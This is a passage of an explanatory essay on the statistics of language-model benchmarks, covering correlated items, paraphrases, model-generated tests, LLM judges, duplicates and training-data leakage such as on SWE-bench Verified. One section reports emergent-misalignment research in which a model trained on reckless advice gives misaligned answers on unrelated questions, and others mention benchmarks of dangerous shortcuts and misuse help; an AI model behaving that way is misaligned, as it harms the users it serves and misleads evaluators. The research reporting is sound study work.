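| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 | 43.3% | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 89.2% | 0.09 | 0.53 | 78.3% | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 0.08 | 0.57 | 90.5% | 0.03 | 0.83 |

At a ρ of 0.5, a question is worth at most two independent items, however many rewordings the evaluator adds. At 0.8, the limit is 1.25. Adding five rewordings to each of 1,000 questions would increase the item count to 6,000, but the effective sample size would rise only to about 1,700 at a ρ of 0.5 and 1,200 at 0.8.

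On GSM8K, the stronger models get different results on two wordings of the same question much less often, but ρ hardly changes. GPT-4.1's results differed about a third as often as Qwen-3 0.6B's, mainly because GPT-4.1 made fewer mistakes. A model that is right 90% of the time will usually be right on both wordings even if the two results are independent. Studies of paraphrasing often report consistency rates, but without the accuracy, these rates are little help in deciding how far to widen an error bar.

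Two flaws bias these estimates in opposite directions. The calculation of d can pick the same wording twice, which always counts as agreement and makes ρ too high. With six wordings per question, for example, correcting this would lower the GSM8K values to between 0.43 and 0.48. The second flaw is that some rewordings probably changed the question. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the original GSM8K problems and averaged 89.7% over all wordings, but it reached 93.6% when Faghih and colleagues counted only the majority result for each problem. This suggests that most wordings preserved the question and a few were faulty. When the researchers filtered the rewordings more strictly, the share of problems on which GPT-4.1's original and majority results differed fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. Faulty rewordings lower ρ, so the true value for good paraphrases may be higher than in the table.

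The higher values on MATH-500 may reflect a wider range of difficulty. If some problems are far beyond a model and others are easy for it, the wording has less influence on the result. The MATH-500 sample also had only 152 problems, so its estimates are less certain.

Multiple-choice tests show a similar mix of agreement and disagreement. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and five rewordings. On average, a model chose the same option for all six wordings on about 70% to 85% of questions. Some of the most consistent models were among the worst. The bottom six had almost identical scores, between 22% and 27% on every benchmark, as if they always chose the same option number. A model that did this would get the same result for every wording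 of a question, so ρ would be exactly 1.

Lunardi and colleagues also recalculated each model's score 1,000 times, picking a random wording of every question each time. Because the questions stay the same, the spread of these scores includes only the variance within groups, a fraction 1 − ρ of the total. It is easy to mistake for an error bar, but it understates the uncertainty about new questions. For 1,000 questions, a score of 75% and a ρ of 0.5, these scores would have a standard deviation of 1.0 points, while the standard error for generalized accuracy is 1.4 points. A higher ρ would reduce the spread without changing the uncertainty about new questions.

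For open-ended prompts, replacing repeated runs with paraphrases may add little variety to the responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar the outputs of language models are, compared responses from 42 models by converting them to numerical vectors that represent their meaning. The average similarity was 0.82 between responses to the same prompt and 0.78 between responses to different paraphrases of it. These figures measure similarity of text and cannot be converted into ρ for a score.

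### Shared passages and translations

Besides DROP, Miller compares cluster-robust and naive standard errors for RACE-H, which also asks several questions about each passage, and for MGSM, which contains grade-school mathematics problems in ten languages. If r is the ratio of the two standard errors, the design effect is r², and for groups of m items

ρ = (r² − 1)/(m − 1).

The table adds the resulting ρ and effective sample size to his figures, using the average group size for m.

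| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Items per group | r | ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives only about a third as much information about a model's generalized accuracy. Group size and correlation contribute about equally to this loss of information. DROP's ratio would fall from 3.05 to about 1.5 if either factor alone changed, with 3.3 questions per passage instead of 16.4 or with the ρ of RACE-H.

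The difference in ρ probably comes from the kinds of questions. DROP questions require counting, adding and comparing details from a paragraph, so several may depend on the same few facts. A model that misreads who did what will get all of those questions wrong. RACE-H questions come from English exams for high-school students and cover main ideas, implied meanings and inferences. Exam writers have a reason to avoid asking the same thing twice, since they would learn little more about the student from a repeated question.

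The model's accuracy may also be a factor. The naive standard error for RACE-H implies a score of about 92%. At that level, many of the remaining errors could be isolated slips or the result of a wrong answer key, neither of which would affect the other questions about the passage.

The estimate for DROP is somewhat too high if its passages have very different numbers of questions. For example, if the standard deviation of the group sizes were half their average, ρ would be 0.43. Rounding matters more for RACE-H, where the published standard errors are consistent with a ρ from about 0.08 to 0.12. The figures are from November 2024 and describe Anthropic models of that time. Newer models could have different correlations on the same passages.

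On MGSM, ρ for translations is 0.28, about half the value for paraphrases on GSM8K, even though a translation keeps the numbers, the reasoning and the answer. The two figures come from different models, so the comparison is loose, but changing the language plausibly affects difficulty more than rewording a problem in English. A model may be able to do the reasoning but misread the problem in a language that is rare in its training data. Translation errors would also lower ρ.

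Each MGSM item belongs to two groups, its problem and its language. Grouping by problem is right for a claim about grade-school mathematics in these ten languages. Every problem appears in all ten, so differences between languages cannot change the score from one set of problems to the next. But for a claim about mathematics in the world's languages generally, the ten languages are also a sample, and a small one. Adding more problems would not help much, because 250 problems in Swahili give little information about how a model would do in Quechua.

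Templates can create the same double grouping. If a bias test fills every template with the same forty names, each item shares a template with some items and a name with others. Grouping the items only by template accounts for the choice of templates but not the choice of names.

### Repeated runs

Repeated runs of one item use the same text, so their correlation depends entirely on how random the model's answers are. Here ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between items, and the rest is variance between runs of the same item.

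Miller considers a model whose chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance across questions is 1/12 and the average run-to-run variance is 1/6, so ρ is 1/3. Running each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. More runs can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, so unlimited runs of one question count as at most three independent results.

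Evaluators sometimes lower the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, hoping for a more precise score. At a temperature of zero, the model in Miller's case would always solve the questions it previously had more than a one-half chance of solving, and always fail the others. The run-to-run variance disappears, but the variance across questions triples to 1/4, which equals the previous total variance. A single run is therefore exactly as noisy as before, ρ rises to 1, and further runs add no information.

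Correlations can be high even when the output is random. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) covers a related case, in which language models judged ten times whether a given response was correct. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Because ρ was calculated separately for responses that were actually correct and actually incorrect, the agreement goes beyond what the responses' correctness would produce, and much of it is the same mistake made repeatedly. Larger models did not have noticeably lower correlations than smaller ones.

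Safety research often runs a few prompts many times because the behavior of interest is rare. One example is research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied this in one model with 14 billion parameters and listed how many distinct prompts produced each set of answers. In one experiment, 5,200 answers came from 8 questions, in another 2,100 came from 83 prompts, and in a third 670 came from 52. A list of 195 test entries contained only 75 distinct prompts.

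Nadaf's analysis uses the prompt as the unit, which makes the error bar much wider. In the experiment with 2,100 answers, the model trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating all the answers as independent would have given an interval of about ±1.9 points, less than a third as wide. The width of the published interval implies that the rate had a standard deviation of about 31 points across prompts, so the model gave misaligned answers often on some prompts and rarely on others.

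Counting every answer separately can also change the estimate if some prompts have more answers than others, although Nadaf writes that it only narrows the interval. In this experiment, eight standard questions had 150 answers each and the other 75 prompts had 12 each, so the eight supplied more than half of the data. Nadaf reports elsewhere in the paper that the same baseline is 27.7% when averaged over prompts and 23.0% when averaged over answers.

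In one analysis, the choice of unit changed the conclusion. Nadaf wanted to show that a certain effect was absent, or at least smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. The test treated all 195 entries as separate observations and could detect effects of 0.335 standard deviations or more, so it seemed sensitive enough. With the 75 prompts as the unit, the smallest detectable effect would rise to as much as 0.54. Nadaf therefore still reported that the test had detected no effect, but withdrew the claim that any effect must be small.

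Even the number of distinct prompts can overstate the amount of independent evidence. In the experiment with eight questions, three never produced a misaligned answer from any version of the model, and a single question accounted for most of the misaligned answers in every version. The 83 prompts in the larger experiment may also overlap. They are the eight standard questions plus the 75 others, which Nadaf built partly from those same eight questions and from handwritten paraphrases of six of them.

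## Items written or graded by one pipeline

Grouping items by template, passage or prompt allows for correlation within each group but treats the groups as independent. Suppose one language model wrote all 100 templates in the running example. If that model tends to write easy problems, all 1,000 items will be easier than another writer's would have been. Regrouping the items cannot reveal this, because every group has the same tendency.

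### A component that all items share

Write a model's result on one item as its generalized accuracy plus three deviations: one common to the whole benchmark, one common to the item's group, and one for the item alone. If the deviations are independent, their variances add. The group deviations average out over the C groups and the item deviations over the n items, but the common deviation stays as it is:

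variance of the score = σ²(shared by all) + σ²(between groups)/C + σ²(items)/n.

In the running example, the variance between groups is 0.056 and the variance of items within groups is 0.131. Dividing the first by the 100 templates and the second by the 1,000 items, then adding the results, gives the earlier standard error of 2.6 points and interval of ±5.2. Suppose the model's expected score would vary with a standard deviation of 3 points across benchmarks that different pipelines produced from the same brief. That adds 0.0009 to the variance, more than the other two terms together, and widens the interval to ±7.8. Doubling the number of templates narrows it only to ±6.9, and adding more can't narrow it below about ±5.9.

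A shared component of this size corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.005 between any two items. An evaluator can't detect the component from one pipeline's results, because a benchmark that is 3 points too easy looks the same as a slightly better model. Hurlbert's lake experiment had the same flaw because it used only one spot at each depth. Estimating the component requires running other pipelines.

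Comparisons between models are partly protected, because subtracting one score from the other removes any effect that the two models share. Effects that differ between models remain, for example when a generator's style suits models from its own family.

### What each stage makes uniform

A typical pipeline has a seed list, a generator, a filter and a grader. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines two pipelines in which a model first lists attributes, such as topic, with several possible values for each. A program draws a combination at random, and the model writes a question and answer to fit it. The seed list limits the subject matter of the whole benchmark, so if probability is not on the list, further draws are unlikely to produce a probability question.

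All the questions share the generator's style and standard of difficulty, and the answer key contains its mistakes. When the same model later takes the test, it tends to repeat those mistakes and get credit for them.

Filters that remove faulty items also remove unusual ones. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4-Turbo write eight questions about each passage and kept the first that passed a series of checks, each made by another call to a language model. *InfoSynth* (2026), which generates programming problems, filtered out 539 of the 1,002 problems in one set. The remaining problems were less novel than the original set, probably because a model has more trouble solving unfamiliar problems and so fails to confirm that they work. The grader then applies the same standard to every answer, including any bias it has toward long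 or confident ones.

Human review does not usually catch this uniformity, because reviewers judge items one at a time. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) is a set of 1,072 safety scenarios for AI agents, 960 of them expanded automatically. Two annotators checked 160 of these for correct labels, realism and suitable tools, and 95.9% of their judgments were passes. That is good evidence that the individual scenarios make sense, but it doesn't show how much they differ.

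### Why evaluators use such pipelines anyway

Pipelines save a lot of human work. Each InfoSynth set of about 1,000 initial problems took 13 to 15 hours of human work, and human checkers found 96% to 98% of the results correct. A pipeline can also produce new items whenever models may have seen the old ones, and it can cover rare situations that few people could write about. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous shortcuts, needs scenarios that combine specialist knowledge with working software tools, and its developers considered crowdsourcing impractical.

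A pipeline can be the better choice even on purely statistical grounds. At a score of 75%, 100 independent human-written items give an interval of ±8.5 points, while 1,000 generated items that are independent apart from a 3-point shared component give ±6.5 points. The human-written set is more precise only if the shared component exceeds about 4 points.

### How varied model-written items are

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation tests and told them to vary the topic, length and style. In Bemba and Aymara, two languages with little text online, each model's texts on different topics resembled each other more than they resembled another model's texts. All three models used a less varied vocabulary than human writers, and 22% of Gemini's texts were highly repetitive. In English, the models'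 vocabularies were about equally varied, and the texts did not cluster by model.

Other evidence on English text is mixed. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compared the average similarity of questions within each test. Most generators' questions were as varied as those by human writers, but GPT-4.1's were less varied, though clear and correct. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), a study of training data, human responses scored 89 on a measure of diversity and model responses scored 80, but the gap in variety of meaning was small. InfoSynth's problems were more varied than the human-written ones it started from.

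Evaluators can use measures like these to detect a narrow benchmark, but they have to compare scores to tell whether a benchmark is uniformly too easy.

### What happens when the generator changes

Gill and colleagues recreated parts of two reading benchmarks, DROP and CondaQA (which tests whether models understand negation). They followed the original guidelines but used GPT-4-Turbo instead of human writers. The table shows how five models scored on valid questions from each version. The DROP scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the CondaQA scores are accuracies.

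| Model | DROP: human-written | DROP: generated | CondaQA: human-written | CondaQA: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |

On DROP, every model gained between 17 and 24 points, but their order stayed the same. On CondaQA, the average gain was only 7 points, yet GPT-4o rose from last place to first. The generated CondaQA questions came from a sample of 114 passages, so standard errors are around 4 points or more, and some of the reordering may be due to chance.

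The shift on DROP is far too large for that explanation. Part of it probably comes from filtering, because the original writers had to produce questions that an older model could not answer, and Gill and colleagues dropped this rule. But filtering is itself part of a pipeline. If the two versions were random draws from a population of pipelines, a 21-point gap would suggest a shared component with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Two draws are too few for a usable estimate, but the 3 points assumed earlier does not look too high.

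Yuan and colleagues measured the advantage that models have on tests they wrote themselves. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models, and compared this ratio between generated and human-written benchmarks. Across seven generators, the ratio was higher on the model's own benchmark by an average of 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in language understanding. If the reference models average 70% accuracy, these are advantages of about 7 and 4 percentage points. Wrong answers in the key accounted for 67% of the effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, and subject matter and style accounted for the rest. Correcting the answer key should therefore remove most of the advantage.

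In Xu and colleagues' translation tests, each of the three models came first on the benchmark it wrote and graded. Writing the texts raised a model's rank by only 0.1 to 0.2 places on average when an unrelated program did the grading, and by 0.3 to 0.6 places when the model also graded. The effect was weak for texts written in English. On English chat prompts it was near zero for Gemini and Claude, though GPT-4.1 still gained 0.2 places.

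Several teams found little or no such advantage. For *DevBench* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, three models from different companies each wrote 684 candidate items. Models did no better on items from their own family, and the rankings from the three sets correlated at 0.91 or higher. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) used generators from four families to write reasoning problems, and no family came first on its own test. When *RankJudge* (2026) replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the generator, only the ranks of those two models changed materially. Rankings on *RoleConflictBench* (2025) also changed little when another model regenerated its scenarios.

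These results are reassuring about rankings but much less so about absolute scores, because a ranking does not change when a new generator makes the test 20 points easier for every model. DROP is an example of this. Generated items are therefore often good enough to show that one model beats another, at least if neither model wrote them. They are less reliable for showing that a model gets 75% of such problems right or refuses 99% of harmful requests.

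### The instruction format

All items in a benchmark usually come with the same instructions, which can shift every result in the same way. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested models that fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. With standard decoding and the same GSM8K problems, one model scored between 71.7% and 77.3% under six instruction formats, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The choice of format alone therefore makes a score from a single format uncertain by about ±4 points.

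The gap between standard decoding and a faster method, Elastic-Cache, varied less across formats than the scores themselves, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points. Subtracting one score from the other removed much of the variation they shared, but not enough to settle the comparison. Elastic-Cache was ahead under two formats and behind under four. Switching between near-identical formats had less effect, changing standard decoding's score by at most 1.1 points.

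The form of the question can matter more than its wording. Marcuzzi and colleagues asked models to choose between two people or statements, and also asked a yes-or-no question about each one separately. They measured bias on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means the model always favors the same side. On RedditBias, which pairs stereotypical sentences with anti-stereotypical ones, ten models scored between 0.51 and 0.82 when they had to choose and between 0.02 and 0.16 when they judged each sentence alone. An evaluator who used only yes-or-no questions could add thousands of sentences and become more certain that the models had little bias.

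### One model grading every answer

For open-ended tasks, a language model often grades the answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much this adds to the error. Nine judge models rated answers from 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt configurations each. The judges used a scale from 0 to 5 and rated each answer three times. The requests came from three established benchmarks and a new set that Anand selected to separate the systems. With n items, J judges and one rating per answer from each judge, the error variance of a system's score, relative to other systems, is

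σ²(system × item)/n + σ²(system × judge)/J + σ²(remainder)/(nJ).

If a judge is equally strict with every system, its strictness does not affect comparisons between them. The system × judge term captures disagreement about which systems are better, as when one judge scores long answers higher and another does not. Only adding judges can reduce this term, because it does not depend on n, the number of items.

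On MT-Bench, one of the benchmarks, a gap between two systems had to exceed 0.63 points to be statistically significant with 30 items and one judge. The threshold was 0.54 with the full 80 items, and Anand's variance estimates imply that it would still be about 0.47 with unlimited items. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, all below the threshold, with a median of 0.17 points. Across the four sets of requests, error bars from resampling only the items were 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow.

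The size of the judge component depends on which judges count as acceptable. Anand treated the systems as the test takers and calculated the highest reliability a single judge could reach with unlimited items. This maximum ranged from 0.60 to 0.79 across the four sets when the panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With six current models, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.93.

The grading method mattered even more than the panel. When judges picked the better of two answers instead of giving points, the limit rose to 0.99. This result comes from only 11 systems, but even the lower end of its interval, 0.93, is above the limits for the full panel's ratings. But pairwise grading has its own shared component, which is answer order. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, so evaluators need to show every pair in both orders.

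Repeated ratings from one judge are a poor substitute for ratings from different judges. On VerifyBench, the easier of the two test sets in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, ten ratings from even the judge with the least correlated ratings were equivalent to only 1.81 independent ones. Twenty would be equivalent to 1.89, and the total would never reach 2, however many were added. A standard statistical method that infers a judge's error rate from the consistency of its repeated ratings also underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set, because it counted repeated errors as reliable answers.

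### Using several generators and judges

If P pipelines contribute equally and their deviations are independent, the shared term falls to σ²(shared by all)/P. Yuan and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. Raising the number of items per subject from 50 to 200 left the models' average advantage on the combined benchmark at 0.021. Using seven generators instead of three, with the total number of items fixed, reduced it from 0.031 to 0.008.

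A model's advantage on its own questions is the easiest part to dilute, because with seven generators each model writes only a seventh of the test. Habits common to all the generators would remain. If the deviations of different pipelines have a correlation r, the shared term becomes

σ²(shared by all) × [r + (1 − r)/P].

With a 3-point component, using four independent pipelines would reduce its contribution from ±5.9 to ±2.9 points. If the pipelines' errors are correlated at r = 0.5, four pipelines would reduce it only to ±4.6, and adding more could not bring it below ±4.2. Correlated errors would also make the pipelines' results differ less, so estimating the component from those differences would understate it.

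Nobody appears to have measured r for generators directly. *Artificial Hivemind* found that different models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, sometimes with long identical passages. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that answers to the same request look similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas exceeded the original study's similarity threshold, although the original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often. The critique also found that better prompts reliably increase variety, which suggests that evaluators should vary generators' instructions as well as the generators. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) points out that companies increasingly train models on the outputs of other families, which would raise r.

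The evidence of shared mistakes is much stronger for judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

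Better judges may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three judges worth only 1.4 independent ones. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The added independence is useful for estimating uncertainty, but the mixed panel was less accurate than the three strongest judges alone, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

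These findings are compatible with Anand's advice to add judges. Averaging over a panel removes disagreements between judges but leaves the mistakes they share. In one of Anand's analyses, going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, while the correlation with human experts' rankings rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and then leveled off.

Detecting habits that all models share requires a comparison with something the models did not produce, such as human-written questions or human grades. Even a small set helps. If the evaluator in the running example added 100 independent human-written problems, the difference between the two scores would have an interval of about ±10 points. The evaluator could miss a 3-point shift but would easily detect one as large as the 21 points on DROP.

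## Duplicated and leaked items

Benchmark developers often collect human-written questions from exam papers, websites and code repositories. The same question may appear several times in these sources, and the companies that train models also collect text from them. A question can therefore end up in the test twice, or in both the test and a model's training data.

An exact copy within a test works like a second run of the same item, so ρ is usually close to 1.

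### When duplicates matter

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* from fifteen years of Taiwan's national examinations. They extracted 629,343 questions and merged the 42% that were reprints of earlier ones. They then ran the same check on TMMLU+, an older benchmark drawn largely from the same exams, and found that 1,720 of its 23,072 items fall into 821 groups of duplicates.

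Most of these groups must be pairs, because 821 pairs would account for 1,642 of the 1,720 items. If the other 78 items turn 78 of the pairs into triples, the formula for unequal groups gives a design effect of 1.08 at ρ = 1, which makes the standard error only 4% larger than the naive one. If all 78 were instead copies of a single question, the increase would be 16%. These counts cover the whole dataset, including the parts meant for training. More than half of the groups have copies in different parts, so the effect on a score from the test set alone is probably even smaller.

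Duplicates matter much more in *FUSE*, in which Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how readily 12 commercial models help with chemical and biological misuse. One of their measures is the share of 200 open-ended queries that a model refuses or leaves unanswered. They took 66 of the queries from ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, and later found that these amounted to only 28 distinct queries: groups of 12, 9, 7 and 4 near-duplicates, four groups of three, two pairs and 18 single queries. The other 134 queries have no near-duplicates, so the full set contains 28 + 134 = 162 distinct queries.

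Jin and colleagues conclude that an interval computed as if all 200 queries were independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. If results within each group are fully correlated, this factor is correct for an average that counts each group once, but too small for the plain average over all 200 queries. In the plain average, the group of 12 has twelve times the weight of a single query but provides only one independent result.

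The squared group sizes add up to 352 for the ProtocolQA queries and 134 for the rest, 486 in total. Dividing by 200 gives a design effect of 2.43 and an effective sample size of 82. If a model refuses half of the queries, the 95% interval is ±10.8 points. An effective sample size of 162 would give ±7.7 points.

| Set | Items | Distinct items | Effective sample size at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMMLU+ | 23,072 | 22,173 | about 21,300 |
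| *FUSE* queries | 200 | 162 | 82 |
| ProtocolQA queries alone | 66 | 28 | 12 |

The number of distinct items equals the effective sample size only if every item has the same number of copies. Otherwise it is too high, because items with more copies get more weight in the average. In *FUSE*, the group of 12 accounts for 46% of the correlated pairs. Deleting 38 redundant queries would therefore nearly double the effective sample size, from 82 to 162.

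No two of the *FUSE* queries are identical, so the true correlation ρ is probably below 1. For example, two queries could share most of a long procedure but ask about different steps. If ρ were 0.5, the effective size would be 117. Deleting the near-duplicates would improve precision if ρ is above about 0.16.

### Leakage as a shock to whole groups

Test items can also have copies in a model's training data. In TMMLU+, 136 of the 20,160 test items also appear in the parts of the dataset meant for training, validation or worked examples. A model whose accuracy on these items rose from 60% to 100% because it had learned them would gain only 0.3 percentage points overall.

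Contamination can be far more serious when a whole source leaks. A web page with a reading passage may also contain all the questions about it, and a code repository contains the fixes for its old bugs. Every item from that source then becomes easier at the same time.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% on every item, and its results are independent. Each source has a 20% chance of having leaked, and the model answers every item from a leaked source correctly. Its expected score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. The success rate is 40 points above this average in the leaked groups and 10 points below it in the others, so

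variance between groups = 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.04.

The total variance of a single result is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so leakage alone creates a ρ of 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17. With groups of ten, the design effect is 2.5. In this model, ρ always equals (s − p)/s, the share of the score that comes from leakage, where s is the expected score and p is the true accuracy. On a real benchmark, sources also differ in difficulty, so a high ρ is not by itself evidence of leakage.

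With 1,000 items in 100 groups, the naive interval around 60% is ±3.0 points and the corrected interval is ±4.8. The corrected interval has the right width for a score that varies around 60%, but the true accuracy is 50%, so the interval would contain it only about 2% of the time. Adding more sources with the same rate of leakage would make this worse, because the interval would shrink around the wrong number. If every source had leaked to the same degree, leakage would add no variation between groups, so the correction would not widen the interval.

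Leaks also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 50% and 60%, and the same fifth of the sources leaked to both. Their expected scores are 60% and 68%, so the 10-point gap shrinks to 8. If the sources leaked only to the weaker model, both models would have an expected score of 60%.

### Leaked repositories in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 popular open-source Python repositories. Each task describes a problem that the repository's developers have since fixed, and hidden tests check the model's solution. OpenAI created this version in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

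OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description did not mention. The model's written reasoning included information from the release notes of Django, the web framework the task came from. Release notes list many changes to a repository, so a single leaked document could help with several tasks.

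OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI did not publish an overall rate. It also based its decision on an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks.

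OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same kind of questioning found fewer and milder cases. But OpenAI later reported that pass rates on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The pass rates alone cannot show how much of this rise came from better models and how much from leakage. Anthropic continued to report SWE-bench Verified, and according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens the tasks for signs of memorization and leaves the flagged ones out of its headline scores.

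Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the repositories to measure more directly how much the leak raises scores, which a model's recall of a fix doesn't show. They reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. For example, a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. The table shows the pass rates.

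| Model | Original | Description reworded | Names changed | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | 42.3% |

The full disguise lowered pass rates by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest drop, for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, may not be typical because that model was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Changing the names had a large effect, but rewording the descriptions had little. Models that had memorized individual task descriptions should have done worse after the rewording. Many tasks from the same repository share names, so this pattern suggests that the models benefited from knowing the repositories, a kind of leakage that makes whole groups of items easier together.

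Unfamiliar names could also make code harder to work with even for a model that had never seen it. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. Its pass rate stayed at 17.3%, but this is limited evidence because a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant only four or five fewer tasks solved. The number of steps the model took is more informative, since it rose by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks, as expected if the disguise mainly removed familiarity.

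### A case where the effect was small

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, compared tasks whose fixes had probably leaked with tasks whose fixes probably had not. To test whether a model had trained on a repository, they gave it the start of a piece of code that recurs there and checked whether it could supply a rare word that came next. Repeated success was evidence that the repository was in the training data. They then flagged every task whose fix was still present in the repository at the model's training cutoff.

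On models whose training data is known, the method found about 98% of the leaked SWE-bench Verified tasks and wrongly flagged at most about 10% of the others. When applied to closed models, it detected every SWE-bench Verified repository in the training data of every model examined. Removing the flagged tasks lowered the pass rates of the ten best submissions on the leaderboard by 5.2% to 11.8% in relative terms, and that of the best GPT-4 submission by 42.5%.

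Part of each reduction occurs because the unflagged tasks are harder on average. Tasks that take an engineer one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of the unflagged tasks for most of the recent models. The last column of the table adjusts for this by weighting the pass rate on unflagged tasks at each difficulty level by that level's share of the full benchmark.

| Model in the submission | All 500 tasks | Unflagged tasks | Unflagged tasks, original mix of difficulty |
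|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Claude 4 (2025) | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| Doubao-Seed (2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |

After the adjustment, the three models from 2025 lose between 1 and 4 points. Only 149 to 174 tasks remain unflagged, so each of these drops is uncertain by about ±5 or 6 points even if the tasks are independent, and could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's drop of 7 points is less likely to be due to chance.

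Wu and colleagues emphasize larger drops, of 20% or more, on tasks that take one to four hours. These drops are based on only 21 to 25 unflagged tasks per submission. The best submission's pass rate fell from 19 of 42 to 9 of 25.

These small drops are consistent with the larger ones Chen and colleagues found. The unflagged tasks come from the same 12 repositories, all of which the models appear to have seen. Familiarity with a repository therefore raises scores on both flagged and unflagged tasks, so comparing the two does not measure its effect. Disguising the repository removes some of that familiarity. For recent models, leaked repositories may matter more than leaked fixes, although the two studies mostly tested different models.

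Wu and colleagues also applied their repository test to RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark. Models exactly reproduced the missing code up to 60% more often when its repository was in their training data. Repositories in training data may also contain more predictable code, which could explain some of the difference.

### What detection methods miss

Wu and colleagues' method looks for code, so it cannot detect leaks through problem descriptions, discussions or release notes, such as the Django release notes that GPT-5.2 recalled. It also misses fixes that were in an earlier copy of a repository but were gone by the training cutoff. In the training dataset they checked, this affected about 3% of the tasks in Python benchmarks and 10% in Java ones.

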